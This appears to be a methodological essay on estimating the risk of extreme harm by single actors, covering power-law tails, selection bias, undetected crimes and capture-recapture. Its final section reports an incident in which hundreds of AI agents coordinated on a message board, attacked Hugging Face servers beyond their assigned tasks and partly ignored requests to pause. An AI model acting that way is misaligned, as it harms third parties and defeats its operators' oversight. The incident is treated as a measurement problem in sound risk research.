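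Clauset and Woodard had this problem even with thousands of events. Economically developed countries had about 700 of the deadly events. For these countries, the estimated chance of an event the size of September 11 was 3% with a threshold chosen by their usual method and 23% with a threshold of ten deaths. For the whole world, a single curve gave 35%, while fitting a separate curve for each type of weapon and combining the results gave 56%. They call their conclusion robust to such divisions, but this is true only in the sense that every estimate stayed above 1%, their cut-off for calling an event statistically unlikely.

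Jeff Gill (2013), a political scientist and not the Gill who co-wrote *Bombing Alone*, proposed in his comment to replace the separate fits with one regression. In a log-normal model, the average logarithm of the harm can depend on several characteristics at once, each with its own coefficient. A power law allows something similar:

α − 1 = exp(b₀ + b₁ ln t + b₂ × access)

The exponential keeps α above 1, and access is 1 for actors who have it and 0 for those who don't. A negative b₁ would mean the tail gets heavier as preparation time grows. Every case above the threshold helps estimate the same three coefficients, so 120 cases might be enough for a rough answer. The model also gives an estimate for an actor who prepares for exactly t days, rather than at most t.

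The drawback is the assumption that preparation time has the same proportional effect on α − 1 with and without access. A compromise, called partial pooling, is to give each group its own α but pull it towards the overall value, more strongly for groups with fewer cases. This makes estimates for small groups less erratic, but the estimate for a group with three cases will come mostly from the other groups' data.

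A few huge cases can also create an apparent effect of time or resources. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* tests for this by replacing each loss with its rank, so the largest counts as only one place above the second largest. The results suggested that extreme events accounted for most of the significant effects in the earlier regression. If longer preparation predicts greater harm in the original amounts but not in the ranks, the finding may depend on two or three people. The effect could still be real, since the largest harms are the ones in question, but the researcher should name those cases and show the estimate without them.

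Given the number of single-actor cases now available, it seems best to let s depend on preparation time and on each resource, because every attempt helps to estimate s. The exponent should depend on at most one characteristic. Access is the strongest candidate, because managers and executives take much more than ordinary employees.

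## Correcting for the overrepresentation of famous cases

Investigators, journalists and biographers give most of their attention to cases where someone killed many people or ruined a bank, so these cases are much more likely than minor ones to end up in a dataset. The chance that a real case ends up in the dataset is its inclusion probability. If that probability rises with harm, the dataset makes single actors look more dangerous than they are, and fitting a better curve to the same cases won't correct this.

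### Averages from different lists

Published average death tolls for lone attackers differ by a factor of eight. According to HSToday, the 52 attackers in the FBI's study killed 258 people, or about 5.0 each. Cengiz and Karademir's data, also in HSToday, average 1.02 deaths per attack. Schuurman and colleagues quote an older figure of 0.62 from Ramón Spaaij's 2012 book on fifteen Western countries.

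Some of this gap comes from a difference in units, since the FBI's figure is per attacker and the other two are per attack. The table shows both units where the sources allow it. The second and third rows come from Hamm and Spaaij. The fourth describes Spaaij's book, and its death toll comes from a Times Higher Education review, *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism*.

| Coverage | Attackers | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attacker | Deaths per attack |
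|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1972 to 2015 (FBI) | 52 | not given | 258 | 5.0 | unknown |
| US, 1940 to 2000 | 38 | 171 | 98 | 2.6 | 0.57 |
| US, 2001 to 2013 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 1.2 | 1.22 |
| 15 countries, 1968 to 2010 | 88 | 198 | 123 | 1.4 | 0.62 |
| 64 countries, 2010 to 2024 | not given | 923 | about 940 | unknown | 1.02 |

In Hamm and Spaaij's data, deaths per attack doubled after 2000 while deaths per attacker halved, because only the earlier period had repeat attackers such as Kaczynski. Hamm and Spaaij concluded that lethality was not rising. PBS's *Lone wolf attacks are becoming more common and more deadly* drew on their database but has the opposite conclusion in its title. Either conclusion is defensible, depending on whether lethality is measured per attack or per attacker.

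One case probably explains most of the rest of the FBI's high average. HSToday does not mention whether the 52 attackers include Timothy McVeigh, whose 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, but they probably do. Hamm and Spaaij tried to find every American case since 1940, and their 83 attackers killed only 153 people in all, so the FBI's smaller group could hardly have killed 258 without Oklahoma City. If McVeigh is on the list, the other 51 attackers killed 90 people, or about 1.8 each, which is also the average for Hamm and Spaaij's 83.

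Whether Timothy McVeigh counts as a single actor depends on the definition. Spaaij (2010), in *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism*, excludes him because an accomplice, Terry Nichols, seems to have helped considerably with the preparations. Russo and Campbell, in *25 Years of Lone Offenders in America*, count him as a lone offender, along with two brothers and two married couples.

Country seems to matter less, at least for the overall average. Hamm and Spaaij's two periods together give 0.71 deaths per attack for the United States, not far above the 0.62 for fifteen countries. But the foreign cases may be a poor sample. For years before 1998, the main database behind Spaaij's 2010 article covered only international incidents, and he could fill only some of the gaps from other sources. Thirteen of his foreign cases were hijackings, but none of his American ones were. Spaaij describes hijacking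 as the preferred method outside the United States, but a database of international incidents would include hijacked aircraft and miss a local attack that injured nobody.

Leaving out a single attack can matter as much as the choice of definition. Gartenstein-Ross (2014), in *What Does the Recent Spate of Lone Wolf Terrorist Attacks Mean?*, points out that Spaaij's book leaves out Breivik. Breivik attacked the year after the data end, in Norway, which is not among the fifteen countries listed in Spaaij's 2010 article. Including the 77 people he killed would raise the average from 0.62 to 1.0 deaths per attack. Gartenstein-Ross thinks it may be better to see the data without such an outlier. That is reasonable for describing a typical attack, but a researcher estimating the tail needs to keep the largest case.

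### Choosing cases by information or by outcome

Schuurman and colleagues ranked the 119 lone actors in *Bombing Alone* by how much was known about their planning and preparation. They kept the top 43 and added 12 others who also seemed to be documented in enough detail. This makes sense for a study of preparation, since cases with no information on it would have added little. But how much is known about a case depends partly on how much harm it did. Suppose that 19 of the 119 had killed many people, and that 15 of those were among the 43 kept. The share of very deadly attackers would rise from 16% to 35%, even though nobody had selected cases by death toll.

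Ranking by information may distort preparation times too, because two years of preparation give a biographer more to describe than two days do. Anyone with the full list of 119 could check how much the selection changed the result by comparing the deaths caused by the 43 selected with those caused by the 76 left out.

Turner, Chermak and Freilich deliberately chose cases by outcome in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*. Many terrorists do not intend to kill anyone, so comparing all attacks by lone actors with all attacks by groups would mix differences in ability with differences in intent. The study therefore used 230 American incidents in which someone died. After adjustment for weapon, ideology and several other factors, people acting with others outside any clear group caused 0.40 deaths for every death caused by a lone actor, and members of informal and formal groups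 caused just over 0.60. With injuries included, the figures were slightly more than 0.20 and roughly 0.30. The differences in deaths alone were marginal in most comparisons.

This design excludes everyone who meant to kill and failed, which can reverse a comparison between lone actors and groups. Suppose lone actors make 100 attempts to kill, of which 20 succeed and kill an average of three people each, while groups make 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed and kill an average of two. Lone actors kill more people per deadly attack, but they kill only 0.6 people per attempt, compared with 1.0 for groups. The study can support a claim about attacks that killed someone, but not one about lone actors in general. Schuurman and Carthy cite it for the broader claim that lone-actor attacks have caused more deaths and injuries than other terrorism, without mentioning that the study covers only homicides.

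Turner and colleagues also tested the influence of outliers by running the analysis four times: with every case, without September 11, without Oklahoma City, and without either. Lone actors were deadlier each time, so the finding does not depend on those two attacks. But the test can't show the effect of the missing failures, because all four versions leave them out.

For some questions, a list of deadly attacks is enough. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* covers the 208 people who killed someone in a politically motivated attack on US soil between 1975 and 2025, whether alone or in groups. They killed 3,577 people, an average of about 17 each, but the September 11 and Oklahoma City attacks account for 88% of the deaths. The Cato Institute estimates from this list that an American's chance of dying in such an attack is about one in 4 million a year. Adding attacks that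 killed nobody would not change that estimate, but it would greatly reduce the average number of deaths per attempt.

### When larger cases are more likely to be included

A simple model shows what selection does to the tail. Suppose that harms above the threshold u really follow a power law with exponent α, so the number of cases of size x is proportional to x^−α. Suppose also that the inclusion probability is proportional to x^b, where b measures how strongly attention follows harm. The number of cases of size x in the dataset is then proportional to the product:

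x^−α × x^b = x^−(α − b)

The dataset also follows a power law, but with an exponent of α − b instead of α. A power law fits the selected cases as well as it would fit a complete record, so no test of fit can detect the overrepresentation of famous cases.

If b is 0.5, a case 100 times as harmful as another is ten times as likely to be in the dataset. A true α of 2.4 then appears to be 1.9. Because 1.9 is below 2, the mean appears to be infinite, although the true mean is 3.5 times the threshold. The chance that a case above the threshold reaches 100 times the threshold appears to be one in 63, when it is one in 630. Selection inflates the estimated chance of reaching h by a factor of (h/u)^b, so the error is largest for the most extreme harms, which the tail estimate is meant to cover.

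A researcher who can measure b can correct the exponent by adding b back. Suppose a collection of frauds comes from newspapers, and a check against court records shows that it contains 4% of the frauds of about $100,000 and 40% of those of about $10 million. Inclusion rises tenfold while harm rises a hundredfold, so b is 0.5. Such a check will usually be rough. If b could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, an observed exponent of 1.9 means that the true α is between 2.2 and 2.6, and the chance of reaching 100 times the threshold is between about one in 250 and one in 1,600.

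### When only small cases are missing

An inclusion probability can't exceed 100%. In the newspaper example, it would reach 100% at about $62 million. Above that amount, the collection would contain every fraud, and the exponent would return to its true value. If the threshold u is already above that amount, selection does not bias α.

The share of attempts that reach the threshold, however, is still wrong. Suppose 1,000 people make attempts and 20 of them cause harm above u. The dataset contains all 20, but only 180 of the other 980. The share appears to be 10% (20 in 200) when it is 2% (20 in 1,000). Every probability calculated from this share is five times too high, whether h is just above the threshold or a thousand times larger. The number of large cases per year is correct, so only estimates per attempt need correcting. To correct them, the researcher needs only a better count of attempts.

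Attacks with many deaths probably fit this second description in countries with a free press. An attack that killed ten people in Germany or the United States in the past few decades is very unlikely to be missing from every list. Fraud and trading losses may be closer to the first description, since a company can settle even a large case quietly. Smaller violent cases are in between. The ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremism, implies this when it describes extremist murders as the tip of a pyramid of violence.

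Estimating α at increasingly high thresholds can help show which description fits. If small cases are missing, the estimate should rise at first, then level off once the threshold reaches the range where the record is complete. With a log-normal distribution, the estimate keeps rising, but the two patterns look much alike when there are only a few dozen cases. Comparing the dataset with a fuller list in each size range is more reliable.

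### Three ways to correct the estimate

If the researcher can estimate the probability that a case of each size is included, the simplest correction is to count each case as 1 divided by that probability, so a case with a 10% chance of inclusion counts as ten. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The table applies it to 69 invented frauds.

| Loss | Cases in dataset | Inclusion probability | Weight | Estimated real cases |
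|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 40 | 10% | 10 | 400 |
| $1 million | 20 | 40% | 2.5 | 50 |
| $10 million | 9 | 90% | 1.1 | 10 |

Weighting the cases lowers the share of frauds that cost $10 million from 13% to 2.2%, and the average loss from $1.65 million to about $410,000.

The same weights can go into the estimate of α:

α = 1 + Σ wᵢ / Σ wᵢ ln(xᵢ / u)

The five invented frauds used earlier, with losses from $1.2 million to $15 million, gave an α of 1.91 without weights. If b is 0.5, each case gets a weight proportional to 1/√x, so the $15 million fraud counts for a little over a quarter as much as the $1.2 million one. The weighted α is 2.31. Adding b directly to the unweighted α would give 2.41, and the two answers differ only because the sample is so small.

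Weighting works badly when some inclusion probabilities are very low, because a few cases then determine the result. In the table, if the inclusion probability for the smallest frauds were 5% instead of 10%, the estimated number of real cases would rise from 460 to 860, and the share costing $10 million would fall to 1.2%. Weights also cannot restore a kind of case that had no chance of appearing on any list.

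Another option is to use only the range in which the record is complete. Suppose a dataset has 200 attacks with at least one death, and the researcher is confident that it contains every attack with five or more deaths, of which there are 30. Fitting all 200 might give an α of 1.9 with a standard error of 0.06, and fitting the 30 might give 2.4 with a standard error of 0.26. The first estimate has a much smaller standard error, but it is biased because the dataset is missing attacks with fewer than five deaths. The range can also depend on the date. For example, a researcher comparing countries in Spaaij's main database could use only attacks from 1998 onwards, when the database began to include domestic attacks everywhere. This method can give a sound α, but the share of attempts that reach the threshold must come from another source.

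The third option is to draw cases at random from a full list instead of collecting those that are easy to find. Suppose a court file lists 5,000 people convicted of fraud, and the researcher draws 200 and investigates all of them. If six caused losses above $1 million, the estimated share is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. Fame doesn't affect which cases are drawn, but it still affects how much the researcher can find out about each one.

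A random draw will contain few of the largest cases. The researcher can instead take all 50 frauds above $10 million and draw 150 at random from the other 4,950. Each large case then gets a weight of 1, and each of the 150 gets a weight of 33. These weights are exact because the researcher set the inclusion probabilities instead of guessing them. For a new dataset, this seems the best of the three methods wherever a full list exists. But it corrects only for selection from that list, and a list of convictions omits everyone who was never caught.

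### The ten worst cases

People often judge how dangerous a kind of actor is by looking at the worst cases on record. But the worst case tends to grow with the number of attempts, even if no individual attempt becomes more dangerous. If n cases exceed the threshold u, the level that one of them should exceed on average is the x for which

n × (x / u)^−(α − 1) = 1

which gives

x = u × n^(1 / (α − 1))

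With a threshold of $1 million and an α of 2.4, the expected record is about $27 million for 100 cases and $139 million for 1,000. Ten times as many cases make the expected record about five times as large, or about 13 times as large if α is 1.9.

A list of the ten worst cases has the same problem. Suppose people without privileged access make 100,000 attempts and cause harm above the threshold in 1,000 of them, while people with access make 500 attempts and do so in 100. An attempt by someone with access is then 20 times as likely to cause harm above the threshold. But if α is the same for both groups, about nine of the ten worst cases should come from people without access, and a reader of the list might conclude that access makes little difference, or even that it makes people less dangerous.

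The list contains some information about α. However many attempts there were, the largest case should be about 10^(1/(α − 1)) times as large as the tenth, or about five times as large if α is 2.4. But an estimate of α from the nine cases above the tenth would have a standard error of almost 0.5, and the list contains no information about how many people tried and failed.

Even the ranking depends on which places the list covers. Gartenstein-Ross ranks Joseph Paul Franklin, who killed 18 people in several attacks, as the second deadliest lone attacker, behind Breivik. Franklin's toll is the highest in the fifteen countries covered by Spaaij's 2010 article, which do not include Norway. But the same article mentions Baruch Goldstein, who killed 29 people by himself in Hebron in 1994, so Franklin would be third at best on a list that covered both Norway and the West Bank.

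## Allowing for successes that nobody discovered

Weights can correct for cases that rarely reach a list, but not for cases that nobody knows about. A hidden success is a harmful act that worked but that nobody recognised, or nobody traced to the person who did it. If there are many hidden successes, the record makes single actors look less dangerous than they are. Collecting famous cases causes the opposite error.

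### Three kinds of missing case

When nobody knows who caused a harm, a researcher has to leave the case out of a single-actor class, because a group may have been responsible. McBride and colleagues could not identify the perpetrators of many of the attacks they started with. Those attackers all at least set out to attack and then avoided identification, so leaving them out probably makes single actors look less successful. At a high threshold of harm, leaving them out may make single actors look more successful, since police try hardest to solve the deadliest attacks and most of the unsolved ones are probably minor.

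In other cases, people mistake deliberate harm for an accident, an illness or bad luck. Leaving out such a case makes the estimate too low at every threshold the harm reached.

Leaving out attempts that someone abandoned without trace makes the estimate too high, just as leaving out recorded failures does.

Suppose a dataset has 200 attempts, of which 10 (5%) reached the threshold h. Adding 10 unrecognised successes raises the estimate to 9.5% (20 in 210). Also adding 200 abandoned attempts lowers it to 4.9% (20 in 410). The two errors nearly cancel here only because of the numbers chosen.

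### How the count of Harold Shipman's victims grew

On 31 January 2000, a court convicted Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, of murdering 15 of his patients, according to the National Archives' *The Shipman Inquiry*. A public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith then examined 888 cases. The Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (July 2002) raised the count to 215 and dated the earliest killing to March 1975.

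Shipman died in prison on 13 January 2004. The next day, a former student nurse read about his death and realised that they had worked at the same hospital in Pontefract, where Smith had found no evidence of killings. The nurse contacted the police, and the inquiry reopened its investigation of his time there. The Shipman Inquiry's *Sixth Report* (2005) identified three more victims, all from April and May 1972, and concluded that he had killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998, 218 of whom had been identified.

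A dataset compiled in 1997 would therefore have had no entry for Shipman. One compiled in 2001 would have shown 15 deaths, one from 2003 would have shown 215, and a current one should show about 250, more than all the American attackers on Hamm and Spaaij's list killed together. The case could easily have stayed hidden for longer. The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* describes how police looked into another doctor's concerns in March 1998, found no substance in them and closed the investigation on 17 April. Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest that September.

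Shipman's position helped him hide the harm as well as cause it, because he could certify his patients' causes of death himself. The Shipman Inquiry found that death registration, cremation certificates and coroners' investigations had all failed to deter or detect him. If hidden successes are generally more common among people with privileged access, the record understates the importance of access.

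Late discovery also leaves a less certain record. Medical records survived for only 28 of the 133 deaths that Shipman certified at Pontefract, and Smith could not reach a conclusion about 45 of the 137 deaths she considered there. Her estimate that he killed ten to fifteen patients at the hospital is based, in her words, on "impression rather than analysis".

The figure for his later career has better support. Richard Baker, a professor of clinical governance, compared the deaths that Shipman certified with those certified by other local doctors and found an excess of about 236. Smith pointed out that if half of the 45 deaths she had called suspicious were killings, her count would be 237 or 238. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because she only assumed the share was half, and any share from none to all would give a total between 215 and 260. Still, Baker's method shows that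 a researcher can estimate hidden harm without identifying each victim, given a good measure of the harm to expect in normal conditions.

### Fraud at companies that had to change auditor

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the hidden share of fraud from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. After the scandal at its client Enron ruined Andersen's reputation in late 2001, its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and investors also grew suspicious of those clients.

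Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could expose these frauds but could not have deterred them, because nobody had expected it.

The calculation needs two assumptions: that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. Then

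share detected in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

For frauds that auditors helped to expose, the ratio was 0.29. There were 21 such frauds, which implies seven among the former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among the other companies (0.6%). The ratio was 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general, and 0.52 for cases in which the US securities regulator took action. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because a new auditor was most likely to find problems of those kinds. Together, these two measures suggest that about one third of fraud was detected (95% interval 24% to 45%), so the true amount would be 2.2 to 4.1 times the amount detected. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* put the detected share at one quarter.

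If the new auditors missed some frauds, the real detected share is lower than a third. If Andersen's clients were more fraudulent than other companies to begin with, the share is higher. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this on eight measures of fraud from 1998 to 2000, and no significant difference between the two groups from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had passed. But the ratio of 0.29 depends on only seven frauds, and with five it would have been 0.41. The estimate from corrected accounts is much firmer because it uses 168 cases, although they acknowledge that a correction is not necessarily a fraud.

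They also conclude that more fraud goes undetected at small companies, but only one of their three measures supports this. For securities fraud in general, the detected share was 29% at small companies and 47% at large ones. On the other two measures, the detected share was slightly higher at small companies.

These figures all concern false reporting by whole companies, which may involve several executives, so none is specific to single actors. The securities fraud allegations ended in settlements rather than verdicts. A lone embezzler has no accomplice who might talk, so the share of lone embezzlement that goes undiscovered could be larger.

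A low detection rate for successes raises the target probability only if failures are detected more often. Suppose a collection contains 270 failed frauds and 30 successful ones, a success rate of 10%. If only a third of successes come to light but all failures do, there were 90 successes, and the rate is 25% (90 in 360). If only a third of failures come to light too, the rate is still 10%.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

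A method called capture and recapture, which ecologists first used to count animals, estimates the number of unseen cases from the overlap between lists. Suppose one list has 60 cases, another has 50, and 30 cases are on both. The second list contains half of the cases on the first. If it also contains half of all cases, there must be 100 in total. The two lists together have 80 different cases, so 20 are unseen. In general,

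total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both

Medical Xpress' *More than half of police killings not officially documented* (2017) reports a real example. Of the people killed by American police in 2015, 599 were only on a list compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper, 36 were only in official death records, and 487 were in both. The formula gives a total of 1,166, so about 44 people were in neither source.

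The formula assumes that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. Famous cases break this assumption because they tend to be on both. Suppose that 25 of the cases in the first example are so famous that any list would include them. The lists then have 35 and 25 obscure cases, with five on both, and the formula gives 175 obscure cases in total. Adding the famous cases brings the total to 200, so the estimated number of unseen cases rises from 20 to 120, even though the lists still have 60 and 50 cases and share 30.

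Spaaij's and Hewitt's lists of American lone attackers before September 2001 provide a small test of the formula. The lists have 27 and 17 cases, with 14 on both, so the formula gives a total of about 33, three more than the 30 on the two lists combined. Hamm found eight that were on neither list, so the formula's total was at least five too low, unless he used a looser definition. Most of the eight failed, and a failure missing from one list is likely to be missing from the other too.

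Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, replace the assumption of independence with a range. They use the odds ratio, which is the odds that a case on the first list is also on the second, divided by the same odds for a case that is not on the first. Independence means an odds ratio of 1. With lists of 60 and 50 that share 30,

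unseen cases = 20 × odds ratio

The example with 25 famous cases has an odds ratio of 6, which gives the correct total of 120. A researcher who thinks the ratio is somewhere between 1 and 6 should report a total of 100 to 200. The lists can't narrow this range, because any number of unseen cases is compatible with the same three counts.

Other projects can suggest a plausible odds ratio. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens et al., 2015) used two official lists to estimate that American police killed 7,427 people over eight years, of whom 28% were on neither list. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) objected that victims whose deaths attract attention would probably be on both. Lum and Ball estimated odds ratios for pairs of lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, which was possible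 because they had at least three lists for each country. In every country, most pairs had an odds ratio above 1. Applied to the American data, these ratios gave a total of about 10,000 deaths, with 47% on neither list.

That total corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4, and Hamm's eight extra attackers imply at least 2.9. With a ratio of 2.4, the lists of 60 and 50 would both have missed 48 cases. A ratio borrowed from armed conflicts may not suit American police records, but assuming a ratio of exactly 1 seems harder to defend. HRDAG, the human rights group that Ball helped to build, notes in its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that its analysts have typically found substantial positive dependence between lists.

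Applying the formula separately to groups of similar cases should help, because famous cases are then no longer mixed with obscure ones. For the police killings, the groups that Banks and colleagues used made little difference, raising the estimate of unseen deaths from 1,966 to 2,103. Those groups probably didn't separate the victims by how much attention their deaths had received.

Some pairs of lists have the opposite problem. A list of people whom prosecutors charged and a list of attackers who died at the scene share almost no cases, so the formula would give a total that is far too high. A third list makes it possible to estimate how each pair overlaps, but any estimate of the cases missing from all three still depends on an assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) therefore calculates bounds even with many lists.

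Adding more lists does not help to count cases that could not appear on any of them. Before 1998, Shipman's victims were in the register of deaths, but a researcher comparing several lists of murders would have found none of his victims. If 100 cases could appear on a list and another 50 could not, even perfectly independent lists would give an estimated total of 100.

### Cases that have yet to surface

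Some hidden cases will come to light later. If older cases show how long discovery usually takes, a researcher can estimate how many recent cases will eventually be discovered by dividing the number found so far by the share of older cases that had been found after the same amount of time. Epidemiologists and insurers make the same correction for illnesses and claims reported late. The frauds in the table are invented.

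| When the frauds began | Found so far | Share of older frauds found by this age | Estimated total | Still to surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 27 | 90% | 30 | 3 |
| 3 years ago | 24 | 80% | 30 | 6 |
| 2 years ago | 18 | 60% | 30 | 12 |
| 1 year ago | 9 | 30% | 30 | 21 |

The number of frauds found so far falls by two thirds from the top row to the bottom, but the estimated total is the same every year.

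The shares in the third column should come only from frauds that began long enough ago for nearly all discoveries to have happened. Recent frauds enter the data only if someone found them quickly, so including them would make delays look too short. The correction also fails if scrutiny changes, as it did for Andersen's former clients.

The undiscovered frauds are probably larger than those already found, since losses in ACFE's data are much higher for frauds that lasted longer. Someone who assumes that the 21 missing frauds in the last row resemble the nine known ones will get the number of frauds right but underestimate the harm. Where there are enough cases, it is better to estimate delays separately for small and large frauds.

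This method estimates only cases that someone will eventually discover, and discovery may take longer than the period the available records cover. The inquiry identified Shipman's victims from 1972 almost 33 years after their deaths. A researcher who had followed cases for 20 years would have considered the count for 1972 complete.

### Whether very large harm can stay hidden

The largest harms are hard to overlook, at least when they are sudden and violent. An attack that kills 50 people in one place will have witnesses and an investigation, and in most countries it will be in the news within hours, so the number of hidden successes at that threshold is probably close to zero.

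The argument is much weaker when harm is slow. Shipman killed an average of about nine people a year, in three towns, and many of his patients were old or ill. Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. A theft of $100 million from ten million people costs each of them $10, and few would report it.

Even when everyone notices the harm, they may not realise that someone caused it on purpose. A bank may blame a huge loss on the market, and a company may blame a long computer failure on faulty software. Such an event could be widely reported and still be missing from the dataset. The companies that Dyck and colleagues studied each had more than $750 million in assets and published audited accounts, yet about two thirds of their frauds seem to have gone undetected.

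Slow harm that goes undetected adds little to an estimate of what someone can do in 30 days from start to finish. Shipman, for example, killed nine people a year, which is fewer than one a month. Such harm matters a great deal if the time limit applies only to preparation, because it can then continue for decades. Sudden harm that looks like an accident can be missing from the estimate under either limit.

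### Reporting a range

Nobody can count hidden successes or abandoned attempts directly, but a researcher can often defend a lowest and a highest plausible number for each. Let n be the number of known attempts and s the number of those that reached h. If there are between a and b hidden successes that reached h, and between c and d missing attempts that did not, the target probability lies between

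lowest = (s + a) / (n + a + d)

highest = (s + b) / (n + b + c)

Hidden successes count in both the numerator and the denominator because each is also an attempt. The table applies the formulas to two invented datasets. For illustration only, the number of hidden successes for fraud comes from Dyck and colleagues' estimate that the true amount of fraud is 2.2 to 4.1 times the detected amount.

| | Sudden violence | Fraud |
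|---|---|---|
| Known attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Known attempts that reached h | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden successes | 0 to 2 | 12 to 31 |
| Missing attempts that fell short of h | 50 to 400 | 50 to 400 |
| Estimate without correction | 5% | 5% |
| Range | 1.7% to 4.8% | 3.6% to 14.6% |

Without correction, violence and fraud look equally likely to reach h, at 5% each. For violence, 5% is above the entire corrected range, because there are many more missing failures than hidden successes. For fraud, 5% is near the bottom of the corrected range.

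Reporting the midpoint instead of the range would be a mistake, because nothing in the calculation makes the middle more likely than the ends. The ranges leave out chance variation, which is large with only ten known successes. Sun and colleagues widen their bounds to allow for it. If a researcher can't defend any upper limit on abandoned attempts, the lower end of the range should be zero.

The formulas also help decide where more research would be most useful. For violence, showing that there were at most 200 missing failures, rather than 400, would raise the lower end from 1.7% to 2.5%. For fraud, showing that there were at most 20 hidden successes, rather than 31, would reduce the upper end from 14.6% to 11.1%.

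## Counting actors when the actor is an AI agent

People are easy to count, even when it is unclear how much help they had, but AI agents are harder because an operator can copy an agent, stop it, or start a new one from its notes. Before adding AI cases to the collection, a researcher has to decide what each row represents, and that choice can affect the estimate more than the agents' actions do.

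### Five possible units

| Unit | Time window | Resource level | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instance | launch to end of the run | the run's own budget, tools and permissions | runs that share nothing with one another |
| Chain of instances | start of the first run to end of the last | combined budgets, plus the saved notes | one run at a time, each continuing the same plan |
| All copies of one model | the model's first use to its withdrawal | all the computing power that runs it | a flaw that every copy shares |
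| Coordinated set | first contact between members to their last joint act | the members' pooled budgets and access | instances that divide one plan among themselves |
| Operator | the person's first preparation to the end of the act | the person's money, skill and access, with the agents as equipment | a person who wanted the harm |

The unit in the original question is a single instance, which fits as long as that instance can't read what other instances have written or leave anything for them to read.

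A chain of agent runs works like a person who stops for the night and continues from notes in the morning. Each run ends when its budget is used up, but the chain can go on for weeks, so giving each run its own row would make the work look much quicker than it was. It seems right to count a chain as one actor if only one run is active at a time and each continues the plan of the one before. METR found something close to this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. But both were active at once, and the newcomer soon began assigning work to others. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to the newcomer, so this was no longer a chain.

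Counting all copies of a model as one actor makes sense when they share a flaw, since they may then do the same thing without communicating. After the attack, OpenAI responded at the level of the model by withdrawing the research model that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. But this unit is too broad for measuring harm per actor. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 20,000, only 3.5% of them attacked.

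The choice between the agents and their operator is harder. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* observes that across dozens of AI breaches, humans set the objective and agents improvised the means. Counting whoever set the objective as the actor would assign every case to a human, while counting whoever found the means would assign nearly all of them to an agent. A more useful test is whether the person's objective included the harm. If it did, the person is the actor and the agents are equipment. Otherwise, the agent is the actor, and the accounts and permissions the person gave it count as its access. Cases with vague instructions will still be hard to classify, because someone who tells an agent to get a result by any means has neither asked for harm nor ruled it out.

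### One attack coded three ways

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of the agents' hacking ability. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July 2026. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. The roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

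| Coding | Rows | Servers per actor | Repositories per actor | Resource level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor (the coordinated set) | 1 | 41 | 4 | pooled budgets of about 700 runs |
| 700 actors | 700 | 0.06 | 0.006 | one run's budget each |
| One operator (OpenAI) | 1 | 41 | 4 | a leading AI company's computing power |

The middle row's average of six hundredths of a server per agent is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't describe what any agent did. A researcher who records 700 actors must decide which of them reached the threshold. In METR's account, two agents took the decisive steps. One was the first to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and the other was the first to run code on them. If the researcher credits only those two, the count leaves out the other agents' help, but crediting all 700 with the same harm would count it 700 times.

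The effect on the target probability can be very large. Suppose a researcher already has 20 AI cases, two of which reached h, and the attack on Hugging Face also reached h.

| Treatment of the attack | Cases | Reached h | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| One row | 21 | 3 | 14% |
| 700 rows, two agents credited | 720 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 700 rows, all agents credited | 720 | 702 | 98% |

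The 700 rows would also make the estimate look far more precise than it is. The agents shared discoveries and took part in the same attack, so they are one observation.

One row for the coordinated set of agents best describes what happened, but that row does not belong in a single-actor class because it fails the test of knowing choice used for human cases. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board joined the attack, and that agents did so while recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

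A set of 700 near-identical copies is closer to an organisation than to a person, and it needs a class of its own. One reason to count the copies as a single actor is that they seemed to understand each other unusually well, which METR suggests may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But nobody was in charge of all of them, and the most prominent early coordinator sent only about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", since agents got in each other's way and some ignored requests to pause.

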